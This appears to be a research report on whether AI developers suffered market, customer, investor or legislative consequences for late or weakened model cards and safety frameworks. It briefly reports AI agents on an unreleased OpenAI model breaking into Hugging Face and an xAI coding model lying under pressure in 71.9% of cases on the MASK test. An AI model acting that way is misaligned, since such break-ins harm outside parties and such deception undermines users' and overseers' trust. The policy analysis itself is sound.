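The two most important dates are 9 April 2025, when Fortune reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card, and 29 August, when PauseAI UK published the parliamentarians' letter. *Alphabet (GOOGL) in 2025* gives a price of $144.70 for 8 April, and Macrotrends' *Alphabet* gives $159.28 for 9 April, so the actual return was about 10.1%. This is approximate because Macrotrends adjusts its prices for dividends. The S&P 500 rose 9.5% that day, so the abnormal return was about 0.6 percentage points. The prices for later dates come from Stock Analysis' *Alphabet Inc. (GOOG)*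 and are for another class of Alphabet share.

| Trading day in 2025 | Alphabet | S&P 500 | Abnormal return (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April | about +10.1% | +9.5% | about +0.6 |
| 29 August | +0.55% | −0.64% | +1.19 |
| 2 September | −0.72% | −0.69% | −0.03 |
| 3 September | +9.01% | +0.51% | +8.50 |

These figures show no sign that investors punished Google, but the test could hardly have detected it if they had. On 9 April President Trump paused most of his new tariffs for 90 days, and share prices jumped across the market. The abnormal return for that day depends on how Alphabet's expected return is calculated. If Alphabet normally moves 1.1% for every 1% move in the S&P 500, the result changes from +0.6 to about −0.4 percentage points. Compared with the Nasdaq Composite, which includes more technology companies and rose 12.2%, it is about −2. The missing card was also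 already public, since TechCrunch had reported it on 3 April, when fear of the tariffs was driving the whole market down.

The August figures are easier to interpret, but only up to a court ruling on 2 September. Alphabet's shares did better than the market on the day of the letter and matched it on 2 September, the next trading day. After trading closed that afternoon, a federal judge ruled in an antitrust case that Google did not have to sell its Chrome browser, and the shares rose 9% the next day. Alphabet's return over those three trading days was almost ten percentage points above the market's, but it includes the rise after the ruling, so it is not a reliable measure of how investors reacted to the letter.

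A small reaction would not have stood out, because Alphabet's shares rose or fell by more than 1% on 22 of the 50 trading days from 29 August to 7 November. The company was worth roughly $2.6 trillion at the end of August, so a 1% fall would mean that investors expected the affair to cost it $26 billion. A late model card could do that much damage only if it led to lost business or an expensive new law. The shares reached their low for 2025 on 8 April, the day before Fortune's article, and finished the year 65% above their opening price.

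### Users, revenue and valuations

OpenAI and xAI were private companies in 2025, so they had no daily share price. The user numbers in the next table come from OpenAI. The valuations come from funding rounds, share sales and, for xAI in March 2025, its merger with X. The table also includes Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause, because WNYC's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* gives the company's valuation a few months later.

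| Episode | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes GPT-4o's card nearly three months late (May to August 2024) | 100 million weekly ChatGPT users (November 2023); $86 billion valuation (early 2024) | 200 million weekly users (August 2024); $157 billion (October 2024) |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 without a card and revises its framework (April 2025) | 500 million weekly users and $300 billion (March 2025) | 800 million weekly users and $500 billion (October 2025) |
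| xAI releases Grok 4 without a card (July 2025) | $113 billion, including X (March 2025) | About $230 billion, including X (January 2026) |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (February 2026) | $380 billion (earlier that month) | $965 billion (May 2026) |

OpenAI's revenue grew as well, from an annual rate of about $5.5 billion in December 2024 to $10 billion in June 2025. By March 2026 the company was worth $852 billion, according to WNYC.

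These figures rule out a mass departure of customers or investors, but they don't show how fast the companies would have grown if they had published everything on time. ChatGPT gained about 300 million weekly users between March and October 2025, so losing five million people over the missing GPT-4.1 card would barely have changed the total. That total is also a poor measure of the reaction to GPT-4.1, because OpenAI at first offered the model only to developers, who are a small share of its users. xAI's figures are even less useful, because the roughly 600 million monthly users it reported in January 2026 include people who used X but not Grok.

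New features probably mattered far more to users than safety documents did. OpenAI added a very popular image generator to ChatGPT in late March 2025, a few weeks before it released GPT-4.1. Google reported that its Gemini app grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. The parliamentarians' letter appeared during that period, but Google had launched a popular image editor three days earlier.

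Business customers complained, but mostly about things other than safety documents. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described large customers questioning how much they were spending on AI. They also had little reason to stay loyal to one supplier; the finance chief of Fireblocks, a digital-assets company, told Axios that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space". Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, although its revenue rose 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown mainly to rivals' better models, along with customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's models and problems over data retention. No customer is known to have left over a safety document, which is more telling because customers in this market evidently can leave.

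Investors may have welcomed weaker promises. Hermle and Leicht predicted in 2024 that investors would not tolerate a safety policy that reduced their returns. A company that no longer promises to pause is less likely to interrupt its sales. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled in the three months after it dropped its promise to pause. This fits the prediction but is poor evidence for it, because the company's financial results could also explain the increase. Axios reported that Anthropic was by then heading for nearly $50 billion in annual revenue and its first profitable quarter.

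### Governments as customers

Governments were unusual customers because they had asked for the safety promises. They could have required a model card before buying. On 14 July 2025, five days after xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI had won a similar contract in June.

The awards show that a company could win a contract without having published a finished safety framework or any safety tests. This isn't evidence that officials decided to ignore the missing card, because the department must have chosen the companies before Grok 4 came out and may have seen test results that the public had not. xAI's contract had the same maximum value as Anthropic's, although Anthropic had received the highest grade for its framework and xAI had only a draft.

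Grok's antisemitic posts seem to have caused xAI more trouble with officials. Wired reported in August 2025 that the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for federal agencies, had pulled back from a deal with xAI after the posts. The agency still signed an agreement with xAI in September.

In December 2025, less than four months after the parliamentarians' letter, Britain's government signed a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind that gives British scientists priority access to the company's AI tools. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), Baroness Lloyd of Effra, speaking for the government, called the memorandum "non-binding". She said that any AI in public services would have to meet data protection law, the government's ethics framework and departments' own security checks. She did not mention model cards, although the question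 was about safety evaluation and transparency.

Part of the memorandum concerns the letter's subject. In a second answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lloyd said that Google DeepMind would give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. He did not say whether this means access before release. In 2025 the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public did. The government had again accepted a promise it could not enforce, and sixty parliamentarians had just accused the company of breaking the previous one.

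The US government, itself a customer, has punished one of these companies for refusing to loosen its rules. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then named Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported Anthropic's warning that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, decide against them or ask for extra contract protections. The restrictions on surveillance and weapons are separate from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but the case shows that a safety rule can cost a company business. No comparable loss has come to light from a late or weakened document.

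### What investors asked for and what Anthropic told them

The clearest case of an investor objecting on safety grounds came in October 2026, when New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urging the company to pause its planned public share sale. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reported that Levine wanted the company to resolve concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development first.

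Levine oversees pension funds worth $330 billion that serve more than 750,000 people, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). He made a financial argument as well as a safety one, warning that a catastrophic accident after Anthropic's listing could send the share price down sharply.

None of the reports on the letter mentions a late or weakened safety document. Levine asked for a full and transparent answer to concerns that Anthropic itself had raised, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, a brief report based on CNBC's. It put the city's stake in Anthropic at less than $10 million, or about 0.003% of the pension funds, so a threat to sell would have carried little weight. Anthropic went ahead with its plans and on 26 October published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares, Nolan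 reported.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, against 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also acknowledged that its success depends on building the best models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

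That is close to the situation in which the old Responsible Scaling Policy would have required a pause. But the warning is about safety measures falling behind, not about the risk that Anthropic might break a published commitment and lose customers as a result. Nolan and Mills do not single out that risk, though a filing this long may well mention it somewhere. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to "pay real costs for safety".

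A prospectus has more legal force than a voluntary promise, because investors can sue over a materially false statement in it. But the warnings also protect Anthropic, because an investor who has read that safety measures may not keep up will find it harder to claim later that the company concealed the risk.

Insurers could in theory charge more to companies that test or disclose less. Nolan quotes a warning in the prospectus that the whole insurance industry might not have "sufficient capacity" to cover a catastrophic AI accident. If companies cannot buy cover for the worst accidents, higher premiums cannot give them much reason to prevent them.

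### Recruitment and departures

Critics can reply that weakening a safety framework hurts recruitment. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and can choose among employers, and some care a great deal about safety. A LessWrong reader said that people had made career decisions based on Anthropic's promise to pause. Such people might turn down a job or resign over a weakened framework, and the effect would not show in the company's revenue for years.

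We found no employee who blamed their resignation on a late model card or a rewritten framework. Steven Adler criticised OpenAI's revised framework in detail, but he had left the company months before it appeared. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) attributed the resignation to the risks of AI in general. Coxon left the industry altogether, so no competitor with stricter safety rules gained a researcher.

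## Did the companies change what they did?

Criticism may have changed the companies' behavior even though customers and investors did not visibly react. One measure is the number of days between a model's release and its safety report. The table starts with reports that critics complained about in 2024 and 2025, then lists later models for which both dates are available.

| Model | Company | Release | Report | Days |
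|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 |
| Deep Research | OpenAI | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Up to 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 |
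| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 17 December 2025 | 17 December 2025 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | Google | 12 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 (card for Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 |

For all the models released from August 2025 onwards, the companies published a report within a week. The table makes the improvement look larger than it was, though, because the early models were included for having late reports. Some early reports were on time, such as the card OpenAI published with its o3 model in April 2025, two days after it released GPT-4.1 without one.

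Most of Google's dates come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which lists when Google published or last updated each card. A card dated the day of the model's release was on time, but a card with a later date was not necessarily late, because Google may have revised it after publishing it. For example, the list dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card 27 June 2025, ten weeks after Google published the card's first version. xAI also dates its cards by their last update, so Grok 4's card may have appeared less than 42 days after the model's release, although Fortune found none on 17 July.

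### Google's reports up to Gemini 3

Google had probably planned the Gemini 2.5 Pro card before most of the bad press. Its spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April 2025 that model cards were "forthcoming", a day before TechCrunch's article and a week before Fortune's. Google DeepMind's cards for two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are dated 10 and 15 April. If these were new cards, Google was working through a backlog and not just answering complaints about one model. But Transformer had already criticised the release in March, and the spokesperson was replying to a reporter's questions, so the press may have led Google to publish sooner.

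The April criticism did not immediately change Google's policy. In its 16 April card, Google planned only one technical report per model family, plus separate reports on dangerous capabilities at "regular cadences". It has also never listed a card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which it released "as an experimental model only", according to a footnote in its list.

By August, Google was publishing model cards faster. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, the day subscribers got access to the model. That was a month after PauseAI's protest but four weeks before the parliamentarians' letter, so the letter cannot have caused the change.

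Google also published much more about Gemini 3 Pro. It released a model card and a separate safety report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The safety report alone is longer than the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it gives dangerous-capability results in five areas, where that card gave none. In cybersecurity, for example, the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set and none of 13 in a newer one. These results reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. Google also included a less flattering outside finding, which rated the model's potential for misuse in radiological and nuclear matters as "moderate", the second of four grades.

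Outside groups also tested Gemini 3 Pro at an earlier stage. They had mainly tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that came out after the first public release, but they tested a version of Gemini 3 Pro that preceded the final one. Google DeepMind used their findings when it decided whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached a critical level. It then ran its own tests to check that the final version was not materially more capable than the one the outside groups had tested.

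UK AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the company gave the institute "early access" to Gemini 3, and names Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as independent evaluators. Google DeepMind (2025) had named the same three evaluators in December when it described its partnership with the institute.

Google had therefore met part of the letter's third demand, to name outside testers and give the timing of their work, but it gave no exact dates. It had also moved towards the first demand, to treat any publicly available model as deployed. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro report described assessing risks for the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model, which leaves little room to exempt experimental releases. But this rule covers only testing, not the timing of publication. Readers could not learn much from the UK AI Security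 Institute (AISI) either, because it had so far mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

One of Gemini 3 Pro's better results is hard to interpret because Google had changed how it measured the danger. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for a time Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. Google then published a new version of its framework on 22 September 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold under the new version, which Google considered better calibrated to real-world harm. Google DeepMind disclosed all this, but a reader cannot tell how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the new method.

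### The Deep Think update

Google fell short of this standard three months later. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that uses more computing power on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires a new assessment when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". At the launch Google published *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (Google DeepMind, 2026), which explains how the company ran the performance tests, but it published no safety results.

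The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. Model Republic reported that a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after updating Deep Think, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model from the start, and that Google had spent the week pointing users to the previous model's evaluation. Google's product page supports this inference, since it now calls the February version *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*.

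Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought it would be "nuts" if Google had not produced a card after such a jump in ability. He also objected that companies that disclose nothing escape the scrutiny that more open companies attract. Mowshowitz quoted these comments in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026) and criticised Google for publishing "actual nothing at time of release".

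Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics had missed the real problem. He argued that anyone could already get better results than Deep Think's by building a system that used even more computing power on an existing model, so companies should test each model with a large amount of computing power when they first release it. This is a good argument about updates that only add computing power, but it does not justify leaving out test results for a new underlying model.

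There is no sign that the delay did any harm. Only subscribers to Google's most expensive plan and selected researchers and businesses could use the update. According to Mowshowitz, Google later reported that Deep Think looked no more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro once its extra cost was taken into account.

Google had become faster at publishing model cards by the time it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it did not keep up the level of detail it had reached in November. The card came out on time but gave only a short summary of the full set of safety tests Google had run. Mowshowitz considered this "way better than nothing" but still unacceptable for a possible frontier model. Google had a better reason to be brief in December, when Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relied on the results for Gemini 3 Pro because Flash was less capable. That reasoning does not work for a model more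 capable than its predecessor.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI changed more visibly than Google, because it had started with no reports at all. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and the finished version of its safety framework are both dated 20 August 2025. That was about five weeks after the criticism of Grok 4 and more than three months after xAI had missed its own deadline for the framework. The company also published a card for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, later that month, and xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September.

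The February draft set no limits, but the finished framework set two. xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and had a "dishonesty rate" below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. The test puts a model under pressure to lie, asks separately what it believes, and compares the two answers. A model counts as dishonest on a question if its beliefs are consistent and it contradicts them under pressure.

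This limit was undemanding, since a model could lie in 49% of cases and still pass. xAI later reported a rate of 43% for Grok 4, its best model at the time, so it met the limit. Zach Stein-Perlman called the limit "comically bad" in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

xAI broke the rule within about a week. According to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, the model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%. xAI wrote that this did "not currently pose serious concerns" because it had built the model for coding and did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant. It suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because it had taught the model to answer every question that did not show a clear intent to do something prohibited.

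xAI's rule contained no exception for coding models. The company also undercut its own argument earlier in the card, where it explained that people could use the model for general chat and that it had therefore run most of the tests it used for Grok 4. Model Republic made a further objection. The limit was there to reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system, and that risk is arguably greater for a coding agent, which acts on a computer, than for a chatbot. xAI did add that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in biology, chemistry and hacking, which is a better reason to think it safe, but the rule did not allow for that either.

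Because xAI had published both the rule and the score, outsiders could see that they conflicted. Stein-Perlman pointed out the conflict on his website, AI Lab Watch. The Information, a technology news site, reported it around the end of September, after California's governor signed a law requiring large AI companies to follow their own safety policies. Stein-Perlman told The Information that xAI was breaking its policy "and trying to do so quietly".

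xAI's later scores were lower. Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. (Model Republic calls this an "honesty rate", but apparently means dishonesty.) In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company reported 27% on a modified version of the test. It thought the improvement might come from the model's better ability to follow instructions, and it also described penalising deception during training. The limit may have encouraged that work, but nothing in the card connects the two.

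xAI then kept the MASK limit through one revision and dropped it in the next. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, repeats the rule word for word, still without an exception for coding models. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force from 30 June, contains no numerical limits. xAI now promises to release a model only if its risks are "acceptable". It mentions risk tiers but does not publish them, and it does not explain why it removed the old limits, although it had promised at Seoul to give reasons for its changes.

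Grok 4.5 came out eight days after the new framework took effect, according to *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter's summary of the release. The company, which had merged with SpaceX and renamed itself SpaceXAI, published the model card six days later. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) has a section on "MASK-Rectified", a variant of the honesty test. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) uses the variant again, and its list of changes shows that the company corrected the MASK results five days after the date of the original card. The corrections are a sign of care, but readers no longer have a published limit to compare the scores with. In both cards, the company said the document's main purpose was to detail the model's capabilities.

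### OpenAI's rewrite of 2026

The timing of OpenAI's system cards offers little evidence that the company responded to criticism. It published one with GPT-5 in August 2025, but it had done the same with o3 in April. The later dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the model's safeguards, not a late or missing report.

A larger change came in August 2026, when OpenAI announced it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The previous month, agents running on one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had also concluded that Astra, another model it was preparing, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Under the existing framework, reaching that threshold meant halting development until OpenAI had adequate protections.

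Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI had paused two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release. The company was also keeping on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Much of the research on Astra and cybersecurity would stay paused until it met a tougher security standard. OpenAI also promised closer monitoring, safeguards earlier in development, and more computing power to study how its systems reason and act.

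OpenAI said it was tightening its standards more broadly because its models were becoming more capable and were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, not only in response to the Hugging Face break-in. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" and of the need to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI.

This explanation is plausible, because the finding about Astra would have called for new precautions even without the break-in. But a company also has an interest in presenting its new rules as foresight. The finding and the break-in are hard to separate as reasons, since the break-in was itself evidence of what the models could do. Either way, OpenAI was rewriting its rules just as they began to restrict its work, which Miranda Bogen had warned about in 2025. The measures it announced in August were stricter than its existing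 practice, but they do not show whether the finished framework would also be stricter.

### Publicity, law or incidents?

If publicity caused a change, the change should come soon after the criticism and concern the same subject. Google's replies to questions fit this best. When TIME was about to publish the parliamentarians' accusation, Google disclosed that UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it mentioned its extra tests of Deep Think only after The Midas Project's second question. Both times it released information it already had. UK AISI's early access to Gemini 3 would be a more important result, because it gave the institute a chance to find problems before the model's release. The access came less than three months after the letter, but Google had given the institute earlier Gemini models to evaluate, so it may have been returning to an old arrangement.

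xAI's documents of August 2025 are the best evidence that publicity can move a company with a poor record. Reporters had criticised it over a missing framework and a missing card, and it published both on the same day. But it had also promised the framework since February, and new European Union duties for developers of general-purpose models had taken effect on 2 August. Google published its Deep Think card the day before those duties began. Neither date proves that the law was the reason, but both make it harder to credit the press.

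Legal duties had a more visible effect on the documents from late 2025 onwards. xAI stated that its December framework complied with California's law, which took effect two days later. In August it had focused on catastrophes causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but in December it adopted the law's definition, which starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. xAI's June 2026 framework follows the European Union's code of practice, including the term "systemic risk", which Google DeepMind had already used in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. Campaigners had not asked for this vocabulary, so the companies almost certainly took it from the regulators.

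The laws did not always make the documents stronger. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before California's law took effect. Model Republic found it much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding protections attached to them. A company legally required to follow its own framework has a reason to promise less in it. This may explain why xAI dropped the MASK limit, since another breach like the one in August 2025 could by then have had legal consequences, but the company has not given its reason.

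OpenAI stopped some of its training and research after the Hugging Face break-in and the finding about Astra. No late or missing model card had led any of the three companies to do that. Press criticism of OpenAI's safety documents is unlikely to have caused this, because the immediate problem was what its unreleased models could do, and OpenAI had discovered Astra's abilities through its own assessment.

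## Did lawmakers act?

Lawmakers in London, Washington and Sacramento asked whether AI companies were keeping their safety promises, and California, New York and the European Union made some of those promises compulsory. Critics can credit publicity for these actions only if there is some link to the episodes of 2024 and 2025. A link is documented if a lawmaker or an official text cites a late, missing or weakened document as a reason for acting. It is plausible if the timing and subject fit but nobody drew the connection, and absent if the evidence points to another cause. The clearest documented links are in Britain, which has passed no law. California's documented links are only general.

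### Britain: questions without an assessment

MPs raised the matter two months before the parliamentarians' letter to Google appeared. In a written question of 24 June 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, an MP asked the technology secretary to talk to Google about its compliance with the Seoul commitments. Two more questions followed on 2 July, one about the secretary's assessment of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other about what he was doing to make all the signatories honour their promises.

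Feryal Clark, a junior minister, gave identical answers to both questions about Google. Clark said the government expected signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that UK AISI was in ongoing discussions with the major developers about their frameworks. Clark welcomed the priority Google's framework gave to the risk that models deceive people, and Google's plans to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The answer didn't assess Google's compliance, although one question had asked for that. It also didn't say whether UK AISI had tested the model, which the public learned from Google in August. For the question about all signatories, Clark reused the answer without the paragraph on Google.

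The questions name Google and the Seoul commitments, so this link is documented. PauseAI's campaign may have prompted the questions. On 30 June, the day of its protest, an MP also asked whether the government would require testing before release. Clark replied that the government "will bring forward AI legislation", according to Parallel Parliament.

Viscount Colville of Culross made the most direct use of the episode on 21 July, in a House of Lords exchange that Parallel Parliament reproduces. He said Google had released Gemini 2.5 without a safety card, and asked whether such examples added to the pressure for a legal duty to test models. He wrongly placed Google's promise at the 2023 Bletchley summit instead of Seoul, and described it as an agreement not to release any frontier model without a card, which is much firmer than anything Google signed. The minister, Lord Vallance, did not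 correct him or mention Google, and spoke instead about the work of UK AISI. A moment earlier, Vallance had said that it would be "very wrong to try to rush" an AI bill and that a consultation would come first.

The bill had still not appeared in January 2026, when the Lords held a short debate on keeping advanced AI under control, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, complained that the government had "stalled" on its promise of binding rules for the most powerful models. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said that "voluntary approaches are failing". Neither cited a late or weakened document. The debate was held because the head of MI5, the domestic security service, had warned of AI systems that might escape human control, and most speakers were worried about superintelligence. Even Baroness Kidron, who had signed the letter to Google four months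 earlier, spoke about Britain's dependence on American technology rather than model cards.

Lord Leong replied for the government that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use", for example by the bodies that oversee data protection or equal treatment. Clement-Jones asked whether that exempted developers of general-purpose models. Leong answered that the government had to be careful about the level at which it regulated, and said he personally doubted that one bill could cover everything. Rules at the point of use would not address a late model card, because the developer is responsible for publishing it.

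The government also became less willing to discuss its own part in testing. An MP asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release, as it had with Google's Gemini 3. On 14 January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it tests or has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that the institute would publish results where it could, according to Parallel Parliament. Companies had promised at Seoul to explain what part governments play in assessing their models, but if a company does not do so, MPs cannot get the answer from ministers.

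By the autumn of 2026 a different event was driving the demand for a law. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments "remain sufficient". Her reason was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. She asked what companies had to report about such incidents and how thoroughly they tested models before release, but did not mention Gemini 2.5 Pro or any rewritten framework. In what they said in January and September, then, the British politicians did not connect their demands to the documents of 2025.

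### The senators' letters to OpenAI

A year earlier, on 22 July 2024, five US senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, twelve questions about safety and employment practices. They asked whether OpenAI would honour its promise to spend 20% of its computing power on safety research. Fortune had reported that the company never did so. The senators also asked OpenAI to give government testers early access to its next major model and to document how it planned to meet the White House commitments.

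By then, GPT-4o had been available for ten weeks without its system card, but the senators did not ask where the card was. They had instead been reading about resignations from OpenAI's safety teams, contracts that stopped former staff from criticising the company, a security breach, and a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its tests of GPT-4o.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) summarises OpenAI's reply of 31 July. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that OpenAI would keep the 20% promise "over multiple years" and would not enforce its non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual. Altman added on X that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to its next model. These were more voluntary promises, like those the senators had asked about, though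 former employees could easily check the one on non-disparagement.

Two more letters followed. On 1 August Senator Grassley, an Iowa Republican, asked Altman about agreements that might stop staff from speaking to regulators. He described the Post's report on GPT-4o at length, including employees' claims that OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety tests, but none of his three questions concerned the tests. On 8 August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, wrote of a "discrepancy" between Altman's public comments and reports of what OpenAI did. The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024) quotes them as wanting to know "whether federal intervention may be necessary". Their examples included a test of an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved it.

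OpenAI published the GPT-4o card that same day, five days before the deadline the first group of senators had set for answers. The senators' interest may plausibly have hastened it, since a company about to explain how it keeps its commitments would not want an obvious gap. But nobody had asked for the card, and OpenAI may simply have finished it. The documented link is that press reports about hurried tests and silenced employees led to the letters, and the card's lateness apparently played no part.

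### How California came to legislate

The history of California's law predates the episodes of 2025. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training their largest models and to undergo outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the principles in their draft report were surprisingly close to those of the vetoed bill.

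Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, on 7 January 2025, before any of that year's disputes. At first it protected whistleblowers and set up a public computing centre. Wiener added the duties to publish frameworks and reports only after the experts' final report in June, as he explained at a hearing recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). By then Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1, both without a card. Those two releases could therefore have influenced the publishing duties, but xAI's release of Grok 4 on 9 July could not, because the version of the bill with those duties is dated 8 July at the latest.

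At the time, the news article *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* linked the bill to developers becoming "less consistent" about publishing safety reports, and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 as examples. It put Google's delay at "months", which is true of the full technical report but not of the first model card. The people who wrote and promoted the bill were more careful. Encode AI, one of its sponsors, said that it "codifies voluntary commitments" by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Wiener's press release, on the California Senate's website, praised some developers' safety practices as "industry-leading" and based the case for a law on the experts' evidence that the risks were growing.

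The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection came closer to criticising the documents. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its July analysis of the bill, staff wrote that model cards "vary widely in detail and depth", which could make some models look safer than others when they are not. The analysis also cites the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, but for its contents. The experts had quoted Google's warning that a revised model might soon become dangerously good at helping with cyberattacks, along with a similar warning from OpenAI about biological weapons. The committee used both quotations to argue that companies should have to disclose their danger thresholds. The card, which Google had published a month late, therefore influenced the bill as a source of evidence.

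At a second hearing, on 11 September, Adam Billen of Encode AI told the committee that many companies had "already publicly committed" to basic testing and transparency, and that SB 53 would be the first law to hold them to those commitments. Nobody at the hearing named a late or weakened document, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Wiener said the companies had all made safety commitments, "which is great". He was blunter in an interview that month, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, where he said the public should not trust the industry to regulate itself or make voluntary commitments, though he added that this was "not casting aspersions on anyone".

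Wiener had reason to be tactful, because he needed the governor's signature and Anthropic's lobbyist was in the room to support the bill. He might have had the Gemini episode in mind but not wanted to accuse a large Californian employer of breaking a promise.

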